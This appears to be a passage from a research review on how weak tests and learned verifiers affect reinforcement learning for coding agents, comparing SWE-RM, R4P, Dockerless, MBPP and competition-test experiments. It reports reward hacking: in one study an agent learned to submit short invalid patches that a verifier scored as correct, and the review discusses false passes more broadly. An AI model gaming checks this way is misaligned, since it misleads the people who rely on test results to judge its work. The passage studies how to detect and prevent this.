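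Sun and colleagues saw an agent exploit a verifier that gave its verdict without reasoning first. On 4,000 examples, this verifier agreed with the tests 58% of the time, compared with 71% for a version that reasoned first. After about 20 steps of training on the weaker verifier's verdicts, the agent's attempts became much shorter. It had learned to submit short, invalid patches that the verifier marked as correct. With a verifier that reasoned first, training remained stable and the agent's score rose from 52.0% to 55.0%.

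Real tests would probably have rejected those invalid patches, so the error came from the verifier itself rather than from false passes in its training data. An error learned from false passes would be harder to notice, because the attempts could keep their normal length and the benchmark score might even improve.

### AUC and calibration error

Best-of-N results depend only on which attempt scores highest, but reinforcement learning uses every score, so researchers also report two measures that depend on all the scores.

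AUC measures how well the scores separate passes from failures. As before, it is the probability that a random pass scores higher than a random failure, with ties counting as half.

Calibration error measures whether the scores match actual pass rates. An evaluator sorts the attempts into groups with similar scores, usually ten, and compares each group's average score with the share of its attempts that passed. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of the groups:

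ECE = Σ (attempts in group / all attempts) × |share that passed − average score|.

Suppose a verifier gives 50 attempts a score of 0.9 and another 50 a score of 0.2. If 30 of the first group and 10 of the second pass, the scores differ from the pass rates by 0.3 and 0, so the ECE is 0.15. The AUC is 0.71. Lowering every 0.9 to 0.6 would reduce the ECE to zero but leave the AUC at 0.71, because the order of the attempts would not change.

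Like accuracy, both measures normally use the test result as the true label, so a verifier that reproduced every false pass could still score perfectly on both. The appendix of SWE-RM uses what it calls true correctness to derive how the two measures affect reinforcement learning, but the paper's experiments calculate them from test results.

### Two verifiers that choose equally well

*SWE-RM* gives the clearest evidence that a verifier can be good at choosing patches but fail as a reward. The researchers collected over 400,000 attempts by Qwen3-Coder models and Claude Sonnet 4 at tasks from SWE-Gym, SWE-rebench, SWE-smith and R2E-Gym. About 100,000 attempts were usable. They labelled each attempt by running the task's fail-to-pass tests. The paper does not mention pass-to-pass tests at this step. If the researchers left them out, they would also have labelled some patches that broke existing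 features as successes.

They discarded tasks that no attempt solved, because the tests for such tasks are often too strict. This removes some false fails but no false passes. They acknowledge that the remaining labels contain errors, and expect a large, varied dataset to help the verifier learn the correct signal despite them. More data helps with random errors, but not with persistent ones.

In an early experiment, they compared two verifiers trained on 20,000 trajectories each:

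| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from best-of-N selection | 4.7 points | 4.5 points |
| AUC | 0.764 | 0.669 |
| Calibration error | 0.077 | 0.210 |
| Training with the verifier as reward | Steady improvement | Unstable, then collapse |
| Passes to failures in its training data | 2:1 | 1:4 |
| Source of its training data | Several models and task collections | Claude attempts at SWE-rebench tasks |

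The experiment shows that best-of-N gains alone are a poor guide for choosing a reward. It doesn't establish whether AUC or calibration caused the difference, since B was worse on both and had different training data. The researchers did not vary label quality.

The ratio of passes to failures probably explains part of B's calibration error. In a separate comparison, changing the ratio from 2:1 to 1:8 raised the calibration error from 0.080 to 0.349 but lowered AUC only from 0.805 to 0.778, because the change mostly shifts the scores without changing their order.

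A shift of this kind may do little harm in training. The derivation in the appendix uses the raw score as the reward, but the reward in the experiments was each score relative to the others in its group, as in GRPO. This cancels any error that raises or stretches all of a group's scores equally. B's weaker separation of passes from failures may therefore have mattered more than its calibration.

### Adding the verifier's score to the test result

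For their main training experiment, Shum and colleagues combined the final SWE-RM verifier with the tests. If s is the verifier's score, between 0 and 1, the reward was

- 1 + s if the patch passed the tests
- s if it failed
- s − 0.5 if the agent did not finish.

A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 54.8% on SWE-bench Verified when its training reward combined test results with the verifier's score, and 51.8% when the reward used tests alone. The training tasks came from SWE-Gym and SWE-rebench, with 16 attempts per task. Training on the verifier's score alone brought faster progress at first but a weaker final result than the combined reward.

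The researchers also tried a verifier that chose patches about as well but had a lower AUC and poorer calibration. On four other benchmarks, the agents then solved:

| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| SWE-RM alone | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Tests alone | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
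| Poorly calibrated verifier alone | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

Results with the poorly calibrated verifier were 8 to 15 points lower than with tests alone. But the verifier was trained on only 5,000 trajectories, all of them Claude's attempts at SWE-rebench tasks, so poor calibration was not its only weakness.

The 3-point gain on SWE-bench Verified is 15 tasks out of 500, which could be partly chance, though the combined reward also came first on the other four benchmarks. The verifier may help by adding information when all the attempts at a task have the same test result. Suppose all eight attempts pass but only one is a complete fix. With tests alone, all eight would get the same reward, and the policy would learn nothing from them. If the verifier gave the complete fix 0.9 and the others 0.4, the rewards would be 1.9 and 1.4, and the complete fix would get an advantage of +2.65.

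A verifier that had learned the tests' errors might score incomplete fixes as high as correct ones, or higher. The verifier's score also can do little to offset the test result, because a finished attempt that passes always gets a reward of at least 1 and one that fails gets at most 1. The combined reward can therefore rank an incorrect patch that passes below a correct patch, but not below a failed one. We can't tell from the experiment whether it did, because the researchers didn't check which passing patches were correct.

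### Training without running tests

Other researchers have removed tests from the training loop entirely, mainly because few bugs have usable ones. In *Scalable Supervision for Software Agents via Patch Reasoning*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025) found that only 28% of otherwise suitable pull requests in popular Python projects came with tests.

The verifier R4P compares four patches for the same issue and lists the ones it judges correct. It uses neither the gold patch nor the agents' trajectories. Language models tended to accept too many wrong patches when they judged each one in isolation, but comparing patches can expose a subtle difference, such as a dictionary lookup that handles a missing key in one patch and crashes in another.

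Xu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train R4P on six patches that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote for each SWE-Gym task. R4P's reward was the share of the four patches for which its verdict matched the test result. If two patches passed the tests but only one handled `into` correctly, R4P would lose part of its reward for rejecting the other.

On 1,340 patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks, about half of which had passed the tests, R4P agreed with the tests 72.2% of the time. The model it was trained from agreed 61.9% of the time, and GPT-5 agreed 76.2% of the time. In 41.8% of the groups of four patches, all of R4P's verdicts matched the tests.

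Xu and colleagues then trained an agent called Mini-SE on R2E-Gym issues, using only R4P's verdicts as the reward. Mini-SE can search and edit code but not run it. After fewer than 300 training steps, it solved 26.2% of SWE-bench Verified, 10 percentage points more than the untrained model. It solved 32.8% when R4P chose among 16 of its patches. Its test results improved along with its reward, with no sign of collapse.

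Xu and colleagues conclude that the benefits of more data can outweigh the harm from slightly noisy labels. Mini-SE shows that an agent can learn from a verifier that disagrees with the tests more than a quarter of the time. But the researchers did not measure the trade-off between more data and noisier labels. They trained the agent on issues that already had tests, did not vary the amount of data, and did not train a matching agent on the test results. They warn that a fixed verifier may become less accurate as the policy improves, and suggest recalibrating it from time to time on issues with good tests.

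*Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared a verifier with tests as rewards. The verifier reads the issue, the gold patch and the new patch, then writes two to four questions, such as where the fix should take effect and what it might break. Separate agents search the repository for answers without running the code, and the verifier uses what they find to score the patch. Its AUC on SWE-bench Verified was 0.810, compared with 0.667 for the best earlier trained verifier, from the DeepSWE project. Without the questions, its AUC was still 0.783, so they account for only a small part of the advantage.

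The training method filters out some of the most useful examples. A larger model, GLM-5, explored each repository and judged the patch, and the researchers kept its reasoning only if the verdict matched the test result. When a wrong patch passed the tests, the researchers therefore discarded GLM-5's reasoning if it found the error and trained the verifier on that reasoning if it judged the patch correct.

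The same verifier can select examples for fine-tuning. Zeng and colleagues collected 16,000 attempts and fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter model on the 4,000 that the verifier scored highest. The model solved 60.6% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 58.2% when fine-tuned on 4,000 random attempts. Stroebl and colleagues had warned that data chosen by an imperfect checker will contain mislabelled examples, but neither study measured how many wrong patches were selected.

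Zeng and colleagues then continued with reinforcement learning, using three different rewards:

| Reward | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 60.6% | 47.7% | 35.3% |
| DeepSWE verifier | 60.6% | 47.3% | 34.1% |
| Dockerless verifier | 62.0% | 50.0% | 35.2% |
| Tests | 62.4% | 51.3% | 35.7% |

Agents trained with the Dockerless verifier as the reward scored close to those rewarded by tests on all three benchmarks. One reason is that neither reward improved the agent much. On SWE-bench Verified, training with tests raised the score by 1.8 points and training with the verifier raised it by 1.4, a difference of two tasks. The training environments also differed, since agents rewarded by tests had full environments where they could run the project's code, while those rewarded by verifiers had a minimal system without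 the project's dependencies.

### The experiment nobody has run

The final SWE-RM verifier, the SWE-World verifier, R4P and the Dockerless verifier all learned at least partly from SWE-Gym's test results. The audit of SWE-Gym confirmed errors in 26% of one model's passing patches, and other models' passing patches probably contain errors too. The studies also used test results to evaluate the verifiers and the agents. If an agent does worse with a verifier than with tests, the cause could be false passes in the verifier's training data, too few examples, missing context or a policy whose patches the verifier can no longer judge well. If it does equally well, it may have learned the same mistakes from both rewards.

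Varying the checker's strength does not solve this problem if tests still define the right answer. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026), a study of short programs, uses artificial checkers that reject about 25%, 50% or 75% of wrong programs, which separates the effect of the checker from that of the model writing the programs. But it counts a program as correct if it passes all the public and private tests, so it cannot detect an error that all of them miss.

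To isolate the effect of false passes, researchers would have to train the same verifier on original and on cleaned labels, then use each version as a reward. No published study appears to have done this. The experiment could run as follows:

1. Collect attempts at tasks with known weak tests, and relabel the false passes as failures after confirming them with counterexamples or stronger tests.
2. Train two verifiers from the same base model on the same attempts, one with the original labels and one with the cleaned labels. Weight the examples so that passes and failures count equally in both, because changing their ratio can affect calibration.
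3. Compare how often the two verifiers accept confirmed false passes from projects that neither has seen.
4. Train the same policy several times with each verifier as the reward, on a separate set of tasks.
5. Check the resulting patches with tests or audits that played no part in cleaning the labels.

Measuring both the verifiers and the policies would show where an effect disappears. If the verifiers accepted false passes equally often, cleaning the labels would have made little difference to what they learned, perhaps because other projects' tests had already corrected the error or because neither verifier could recognise it. If the verifiers differed but the policies wrote equally many wrong patches, the policies would not have exploited the difference. Two more runs, one rewarded directly by the original tests and the other by the stronger tests, would show whether using a verifier weakens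 or amplifies the effect of a false pass.

Finding no difference would still require careful interpretation, because the cleaning would be incomplete. The SWE-Gym audit was inconclusive for about 37% of the passing patches, and the false passes among them would keep their original label in both versions.

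## Training with stronger tests on short programs

Using test results directly as the reward makes for a simpler experiment than comparing two verifiers. Researchers train the same model twice on the same tasks, once with weak tests and once with stronger ones. Most of these experiments use short programs, because their tests take little compute to run and stronger ones are easier to write. On simple Python exercises, stronger tests made almost no difference to what a model could do after training, and on problems from programming competitions, they helped a little.

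### Three tests per task or 105

The most careful comparison is *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, by Chuyifei Zhang, who followed Rajan's suggestion to train on weak and repaired tasks with equal computing power. The tasks come from MBPP, which has about 3 tests per exercise. A later project, MBPP+, generated about 105 more for each. The original tests set the reward in half of the runs, and the extra tests set it in the other half. Both halves used the same 250 training tasks, training settings and random seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices).

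The main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, was trained with GRPO for 400 steps in groups of eight attempts, with five runs for each version of the reward. Two other small models, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and Llama 3.2 1B, then went through the same procedure. The trained models all attempted 292 held-out tasks, 128 from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval. Every attempt was scored with extra tests, regardless of which tests had set the reward in training.

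Chuyifei Zhang preregistered the experiment, fixing the main question and the criteria for answering it before seeing the results. The weak tests would count as harmless if the data ruled out a loss of 1.5 points or more in held-out score and false passes did not become more common during training.

During training, about 59% of the main model's attempts earned the reward with the original tests and 50% with the extra ones, a difference of 8.37 points. On the held-out tasks, the models trained with the extra tests were only 0.20 points ahead. With 95% confidence, the true gap was below 0.75 points. Five other methods gave upper bounds between 0.70 and 1.07 points, still within the margin.

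Nearly all of the extra reward in the weak-test runs came from attempts that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. These made up about 8.8% of all attempts and about 15% of rewarded attempts. (The paper gives 8.8% as the share of rewarded attempts, but its pass rates fit a share of all attempts.) A team that watched only the training reward would have thought the weak-test models were much better, although they were no better.

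The models did not learn much in either case, which makes the small gap less reassuring. Their scores rose by 2.3 to 2.9 points on the held-out MBPP tasks and by 1.6 or 1.7 points on HumanEval, or about 2 points overall. A loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of that gain, and the margin of 1.5 points is about three quarters of it. The experiment rules out a large absolute loss, but weak tests could still have substantially reduced how much the models learned.

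### What the extra tests rejected

In the main model's weak-test runs, 2,821 rewarded programs failed the extra tests. These are only apparent false passes, because the extra tests can also be wrong. Chuyifei Zhang checked all 2,821 programs against written rules for each task and confirmed that 1,342, or 47.57%, were wrong. The 95% interval is wide, from 36% to 61%, because many of the programs come from the same few tasks.

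Most of the others failed for reasons that had little to do with the program:

- In task 806, a program must find the longest run of capital letters. The reference solution that supplied the expected answers has a bug and returns 0 for "Aaa" instead of 1. As a result, 48 of the 102 extra tests expect wrong answers.
- In task 267, the function takes a whole number, but three extra tests give it a decimal one.
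- In task 771, one extra test asks whether an empty string has balanced brackets, which the task description does not settle.
- In task 781, the extra tests use such large inputs that correct but slow programs run out of time.

The confirmed share was 69% under the first version of the rules and fell to 60% and then 48% as Chuyifei Zhang found more faults of this kind. Of the two other models, one had a confirmed share of 45% and the other, Llama, had 63%, though the Llama figure has been checked the least.

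If about 15% of rewarded attempts in the MBPP experiment were apparent false passes and just under half of those were really wrong, about 7% of passes were confirmed false, compared with 26% in the SWE-Gym audit. The MBPP experiment therefore tested a fairly mild problem. Its extra tests were also imperfect, since they removed false passes but introduced false fails, and the gap of 0.20 points is the net effect of both.

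### Finding the weak tests before training

Before training, Chuyifei Zhang had each model write 16 programs per task and ran both sets of tests on them. The audit score for a task is the share of programs that failed the extra tests, among those that passed the weaker tests.

These scores predicted well on which tasks wrong programs would later earn rewards. Across 216 tasks, the rank correlation between a task's score and the share of its rewarded attempts that were apparent false passes was 0.80, where 1 would mean that both measures put the tasks in the same order. Adjusting for task difficulty lowered it only to 0.79. The correlation was 0.81 for DeepSeek and 0.70 for Llama.

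The audit had found at least one apparent false pass on 77 of the 250 training tasks. On those tasks, 45.9% of the main model's rewarded attempts during training were apparent false passes, compared with 2.1% on the rest. About half of these apparent false passes came from 18 tasks. A team could therefore remove much of the problem by repairing the tests for a few tasks, although for some of the 18 it was the extra tests that needed repair.

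A low score is weaker evidence than a high one, because 16 programs were too few to show a rare mistake. Attempts made during training revealed apparent false passes on 74 tasks that had looked clean in the audit.

The audit also requires the stronger tests it is meant to replace. A team that already has 105 good tests for every task could use them as the reward. The audit would be more useful where the better check is too slow or expensive to run on every training attempt, such as a review by a person or a counterexample search by an AI agent. A team could run such a check on a few programs per task and then repair the worst tests.

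### Did training teach the model new mistakes?

Training with weak tests had a real chance of reinforcing wrong programs. In 11.9% of the main model's groups with at least one program that passed the weak tests, every such program failed the extra tests, so all the positive advantage went to those programs. The figure was 13.7% for DeepSeek and 13.9% for Llama.

Chuyifei Zhang argues that the models nevertheless learned no new mistakes, and that the weak tests selected wrong programs the models were already writing, which training then failed to correct. If so, a team can find these mistakes by sampling the model before training. If training does teach new mistakes, that sampling would miss them, and they could spread as training continues.

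Apparent false passes did not clearly become more common during training. They made up 14.5% of the main model's rewarded attempts in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference that could be due to chance. The share was also flat for Llama and fell slightly for DeepSeek.

The untrained models provide more direct evidence. Chuyifei Zhang took 11 tasks where apparent false passes (programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones) were common throughout training, and identified the typical wrong output on each. On 9 of the 11 tasks, that output made up at least as large a share of the false passes from untrained models as of those from trained models. Pooling the three models' programs gives 7 of 11, and leaving out very small samples gives 10, but on most of these tasks the mistake clearly existed before training.

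The wrong programs also showed no sign of a shared trick. On the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs differed, and a search for signs of gaming found none. Variety alone doesn't rule out that the model learned a faulty approach, since it could write the same approach in many ways.

One reason the mistakes didn't spread may be that GRPO rewards all the passing programs in a group equally, so a group pushes the model towards only wrong programs when all its passing programs are wrong. Such groups had few chances to do this in the experiment because, judging by the number of attempts, each task came up only about three times in a run.

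Pass rates on the original tests rose in every run, so if apparent false passes remained the same share of passes, they must have become slightly more common among all attempts. We would expect this if training reinforces persistent errors along with correct programs, as described earlier. The evidence that the models learned no new kinds of mistake is therefore stronger than the evidence that training did not reinforce old ones.

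### Twice as many steps

Mistakes may have needed more than 400 steps to spread, so Chuyifei Zhang preregistered a second experiment with new 800-step runs for DeepSeek and Llama, three per model with each version of the reward. If mistakes were spreading, the share of groups in which every pass was false would have risen. None of the 12 runs showed a clear rise, and the second half of training was no worse than the first. The number of genuine passes and the held-out scores both rose, so the models were still learning.

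The DeepSeek result is more convincing than the Llama result. The DeepSeek experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 0.43 percentage points per 100 steps, or about 3.4 points over the whole run. Llama's results varied more, and the Llama experiment would have missed a rise of about 4 points roughly 63% of the time. Both models trained on the same 250 tasks as before, so the longer runs provide no evidence about other tasks.

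All three models have between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, and their programs are short. Chuyifei Zhang does not claim that the results extend to larger models or longer tasks. A larger model might find errors that these models could not, and in a long task there are more ways to pass the tests without finishing the work.

### Held-out tasks where the original tests are weak

An average over 292 tasks could hide harm on a few of them, so Chuyifei Zhang looked separately at the 47 held-out MBPP tasks where the audit had found apparent false passes. The main model scored 1.60 points higher on these tasks after training with the extra tests, and it scored higher in all five pairs of runs. Its score on the other 81 MBPP tasks was practically the same.

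This would make sense if training with weak tests had left some general carelessness uncorrected, which then showed up on new tasks where careless programs often fail. But the finding is exploratory, because Chuyifei Zhang chose the comparison after seeing the data. Five tasks account for 60% of the gap, and without them the gap could be zero. Zhang could also have reasonably chosen which tasks to include in 106 different ways. After an adjustment for that choice, the probability of a result this strong by chance was between 9% and 39%, depending on the adjustment method.

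Results from the other models were inconclusive. DeepSeek's gap was 1.39 points in the opposite direction, and Llama's was positive but too uncertain to be strong evidence. There could still be harm concentrated on certain tasks, but the experiment does not establish this.

### Better tests for competition problems

In competitive programming, a problem specifies the allowed inputs and a time limit, and a website runs each submitted program on secret tests. Most sites never publish them, so training collections such as TACO and CodeContests rely heavily on substitute tests. Three groups wrote better substitutes and compared them with the existing ones in reinforcement learning.

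In *HARDTESTGEN*, He, Choi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write programs that generate test inputs. Some programs produce random valid inputs, and others produce inputs meant to make carelessly written or slow solutions fail. The researchers took the expected outputs from correct solutions written by people, and kept a set of tests only if at least two of those solutions agreed on more than 90% of the inputs.

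He and colleagues report that their tests' precision, the share of accepted programs that are correct, averaged about 11 points higher than that of existing tests. Among accepted programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the share that were wrong fell from 39% with TACO's tests to 21% with theirs, averaged over four levels of difficulty. On the hardest problems, it fell from 82% to 44%. For GPT-4o, a stronger model, the average fell only from 12% to 7%.

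In *Themis*, Ye, Liu and colleagues similarly have a model write two programs from each problem's rules, one that generates inputs and one that discards invalid ones. They also have models of different sizes write wrong solutions, and keep about 20 tests per problem, chosen to catch as many of those solutions as possible. They started with the TACO dataset, where about 40% of the problems had five tests or fewer.

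In *CodeContests+*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) use one AI agent to write an input generator and another to write a checker for the inputs. If the checker finds a mistake, the first agent revises its generator. They evaluate the tests on 1.72 million submissions by human programmers, each already known to be correct or incorrect.

All three studies then scored their trained models on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent competition problems:

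| Source of stronger tests | Model or problems | Before training | Original tests | Stronger tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARDTESTGEN | Qwen3-4B | 38.5% | 37.0% | 39.4% |
| Themis | Qwen2.5-7B | 9.9% | 17.9% | 18.6% |
| Themis | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13.6% | 18.6% | 19.8% |
| Themis | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 11.9% | 18.7% | 19.3% |
| Themis | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 15.9% | 18.7% | 20.1% |
| CodeContests+ | Qwen2.5-32B, easy problems | – | 95.8% | 96.5% |
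| CodeContests+ | Qwen2.5-32B, medium problems | – | 78.6% | 81.2% |
| CodeContests+ | Qwen2.5-32B, hard problems | – | 32.9% | 34.0% |

The scores are comparable only within a row, since the studies used different selections of problems. Training with stronger tests led to higher scores in every comparison, by 0.6 to 2.6 points. The published tables don't include margins of error.

In the HARDTESTGEN experiment, both training runs used the same roughly 5,000 problems. The model got slightly worse after training with TACO's tests and slightly better after training with the stronger ones. But the final scores differed by only 2.5 points, which is fewer than three of the benchmark's 105 problems. The difference was larger when the model had ten attempts per problem. It solved 64.8% after training with the stronger tests and 57.1% after training with TACO's.

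In another experiment, He and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on its own solutions to 4,989 problems, one per problem. It solved 36.0% of the benchmark after training on programs that passed the stronger tests, 34.0% after training on programs that failed them, and 32.8% after training on a random mixture. The mixture should have scored between the other two, but it scored lowest, which suggests that a difference of a point or two on this benchmark may be due to chance.

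The Themis results are more consistent, with gains on all four models, but most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning itself. For example, Qwen2.5-7B gained 8 points with TACO's original tests and another 0.7 with the stronger ones. The problems may also have differed slightly between the two runs, because Themis could not produce tests for every problem.

Ye and colleagues found a larger effect with KodCode, a collection of synthetic exercises. When they trained a model on 10,000 random KodCode problems, nearly every attempt soon earned the full reward, so most advantages were zero and the model stopped learning. They attribute this to a severe problem with false passes. Removing problems that were too easy or had too few tests raised the LiveCodeBench score from 16.4% to 17.5%. Replacing the tests on the remaining problems raised it to 19.4%.

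### When stronger tests did not help

A later comparison casts some doubt on these gains. In *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B on about 3,300 competition problems with tests from several methods, limiting each method to about 40 tests per problem. Their own method, RobustTests, prompts a model for tests that make nearly correct programs fail, then selects tests that catch different mistakes. Another, from *CodeContests-O* by Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), revises tests according to how well they separate correct programs from incorrect ones.

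| Tests used as the reward | LiveCodeBench score |
|---|---|
| Tests a language model wrote directly | 65.75% |
| HARDTESTGEN's method | 65.25% |
| CodeContests+ | 65.41% |
| CodeContests-O | 66.21% |
| RobustTests | 67.84% |
| RobustTests with partial credit | 68.39% |

At this size, the HARDTESTGEN and CodeContests+ tests were no better than tests that a model wrote when simply asked for them. The 40-test limit may have put them at a disadvantage, because programs that generate inputs can produce far more tests. But the comparison shows that a more elaborate method does not guarantee a better-trained model. RobustTests did best, which may mean that catching nearly correct programs matters more than the number of tests. However, its developers ran the comparison.

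About 10% of the RobustTests inputs that passed the automatic checks were still invalid. Invalid inputs matter because a program usually has to pass every test, so each additional test is another chance to reject a correct program. If each of 105 tests had an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly rejecting a correct program, about 10% of correct programs would fail. Partial credit, a small reward for passing most of the tests, reduces this effect. It raised the score by about half a point with RobustTests and by 0.9 points with CodeContests+.

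### Why the results differ

The results may disagree partly because Chuyifei Zhang's experiment could not reliably detect gaps between 0.2 and 1.5 points. The Themis gains on LiveCodeBench were between 0.6 and 1.4 points, so the experiment could have missed a similar gain on MBPP. Still, there are several reasons to expect stronger tests to help more on competition problems.

False passes made up a larger share of passes on harder problems. The main model passed MBPP's original tests on about 59% of its training attempts, and about 15% of those passes were apparently false. On competition problems, an average of 39% of a 7-billion-parameter model's passes on TACO's tests were false, rising to 82% at the hardest level. Better tests therefore change the reward more often on competition problems, and each change matters more because GRPO gives rare passes larger advantages.

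**Slow programs.** A competition program that gives the right answer too slowly is wrong, but tests with small inputs accept it. He and colleagues found that 30% of the wrong programs by three language models failed by exceeding the time limit. Trying every possibility is slow but works on many problems, so a model rewarded for it could learn a habit that hurts it on new problems too. The mistakes in the MBPP experiment were mostly tied to particular tasks, and its audit did not count slowness as an error. Nobody has measured how much of the gain on competition problems comes from catching slow programs.

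The better competition tests also produced fewer false fails, meaning they rejected fewer correct programs. TACO's tests accepted 79% of the correct programs written by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and HARDTESTGEN's accepted 92%. For correct programs written by GPT-4o, the share rose from 75% to 96%. Wang, Liu and colleagues found that the original CodeContests tests rejected at least nine in ten correct submissions on more than 4,000 of about 10,000 problems. A model can hardly ever earn a reward on such a problem, so repairing its tests effectively adds a new training problem. Some of the gains from better tests may therefore come from fewer false fails instead of fewer false passes. On MBPP, however, the extra tests introduced false fails that may have cancelled part of their benefit.

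The MBPP runs used about 16 attempts per step, or 6,400 in 400 steps. The Themis runs used 256 attempts per step for about 1,000 steps, about 40 times as many in total, so weak tests had far more opportunity to affect the model. Training length cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the difference in the HARDTESTGEN experiment appeared within 100 steps.

The competition studies changed several of these things at once, so they cannot show which one mattered. A cleaner experiment would use three training runs, each starting from the same set of competition tests. The first would add only tests that catch wrong answers, the second would add only tests that catch slow programs, and the third would only correct false fails.

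## Training with stronger tests on repository tasks

Chuyifei Zhang had about 105 ready-made extra tests per exercise for the MBPP experiment in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*. Repository tasks have no ready-made extra tests, so a team that wants stronger tests must write them for each bug. Two groups did this in autumn 2026 and then trained agents with the new tests. Held-out scores rose by several points for one group and showed no detectable change for the other.

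### How to strengthen a suite

The usual method starts from mistakes that the existing tests miss:

1. Write a wrong patch of the kind an agent might produce, and run the existing tests on it. If it passes, the tests have a gap.
2. Add a check that the wrong patch fails. This can be a new test, another input for an old test or a stricter comparison.
3. Run the extended suite on the gold patch, which must still pass.
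4. Keep the check only if it follows from the issue or from behaviour that the project had already established.

A task from doccmd, a tool that runs commands on the code examples in documentation, illustrates the steps. The issue calls for doccmd to accept directories. For *Arctic-SWE*, Liu and colleagues had an AI agent write a patch that searches directories only for files ending in `.md` or `.rst`, although users can configure other extensions. The patch passed all 49 original tests. A second agent, which had not seen the patch, anticipated the same mistake and added four tests. The most important one configures a custom extension and excludes `.rst`, then checks that doccmd processes files with the custom extension and skips `.rst` files, so a patch with hard-coded extensions fails.

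Sometimes correcting an old test is enough. One test in the same collection had the line `assertTrue(len(acls), 1)`, apparently to check that a list had one entry. Python treats the second argument as an error message, so the test accepted any non-empty list. The agent replaced the line with a comparison to the exact list expected.

The wrong patches can come from a language model or from simple rules that alter working code, for example by reversing a comparison. *Probe to Generate* (2026) used both kinds to strengthen the tests of a repair benchmark, which lowered the solve rates of ten agents by 4.2% to 9.0%. The rule-based tests caught three to six failures per agent that the model-based tests missed.

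For *LoLBench* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks in large software systems, researchers made 1,688 altered copies of the reference solutions. The original tests rejected 61% of them, and the extended tests rejected 96%. But the added tests were written with knowledge of the copies that had passed the original tests, so the 96% is weak evidence of how well the extended tests catch mistakes that nobody introduced on purpose.

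*Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) describes a way to reduce this problem. An agent writes the tests without ever seeing the code of the wrong patches. Its first suites missed 271 of 1,307 wrong patches, or about 21%. After a miss, the agent gets a description of which requirement the patch violates, what triggers the error and what the wrong behaviour looks like. In one task, the first suite tested only mixed whitelists of network addresses. The second suite caught the mistake by adding a whitelist made up entirely of address ranges.

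These three projects strengthened tests for evaluation, as Yu and colleagues did for SWE-bench. Training requires strengthening the tests for hundreds or thousands of tasks, and any mistake in the new tests becomes part of the reward.

### When a new test rejects a correct patch

Running a new test on the gold patch, the developers' own fix, exposes the most basic mistakes in the test. Many repair tests in Rajan's study failed this check. But a test can accept the gold patch and still reject other correct solutions.

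Liu and colleagues found an example among the original tests of SWE-rebench. The program `waagent` left one option out of its help text, and the hidden test checks for the option in the return value of the function `usage()`. The function originally only printed the text, but the gold patch changed it to return the text instead. A patch that only adds the option to the printed text solves the user's problem but earns no reward. Developers wrote this test, and a model that can see the gold patch when it writes tests could easily make the same mistake.

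To prevent this, Liu and colleagues prohibited checks tied to private helper functions, the number of calls, internal constants or wording specific to the gold patch. *LoLBench* similarly excludes tests that depend on internal names. Such rules should help, but finding out whether a test accepts other correct patches requires running it on some. Liu and colleagues did not do this with their stronger tests, so nobody knows how many correct patches those tests reject.

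Zhang and colleagues turned each counterexample from their SWE-Gym audit (a script that had confirmed a false pass) into a test, then checked the test against other patches. They kept a test only if it failed on its wrong patch and passed on the old code, the gold patch and all the task's other passing patches except confirmed false passes. They then ran the surviving tests on half of the passing patches from earlier training runs and deleted any test that rejected a patch unless both of the audit's models had labelled that patch incorrect.

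| State of the repository | Result the stronger tests should give | Did Liu and colleagues check? | Did Zhang and colleagues check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old code | Fail | Yes | Not needed, since the original fail-to-pass tests stayed in place |
| Gold patch | Pass | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong patch that passed the original tests | Fail | Only later, on 20 tasks | Yes |
| Other patches that may be correct | Pass | No | Yes |

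The stricter checks left fewer tests. On a task from pydantic, a library for validating data, five of the seven passing patches were wrong, and each wrong patch led to a candidate test. Zhang and colleagues had to discard four of the five tests because they rejected patches on which the two models disagreed. The remaining test rejects only one of the five wrong patches. The new tests for the pandas task reject all five of its wrong patches.

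Another 81 tasks with false passes received no new tests. On most of them, every passing patch except the gold patch was a false pass, so there was no other correct patch to check whether a new test was fair. The procedure therefore skipped some of the tasks with the most misleading rewards.

Zhang and colleagues' final set of 493 tests covers 143 tasks and rejects 264 of the 484 false passes in the audit. The tests also seem to reject few correct patches. Of the rejected patches that were not used to select the tests, both models judged 96% incorrect.

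### Arctic-SWE: 4,889 tasks with original or stronger tests

Liu and colleagues applied their procedure to the 5,351 tasks whose tests had accepted a plausible wrong patch. The agent produced stronger tests for 4,909 of these, and 4,889 were usable for training. It added about 21,500 tests, or between four and five per task. On 748 tasks, it added no test that counted towards the reward, but it tightened existing tests on most of them. On the other 114 of those 748 tasks, the change may have had no effect on the reward.

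They trained the model Qwen3.5-4B twice on the same 4,889 tasks, once with the original tests as the reward and once with the stronger ones. The training method resembles GRPO, with eight attempts per task, but the advantage is simply the reward minus the group's mean. They then scored the model on 483 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with four attempts at each:

| | Original tests | Stronger tests |
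|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified at step 200 | At most 55.5% | 59.1% |
| Best score through step 350 | 55.5% | At least 59.1% |
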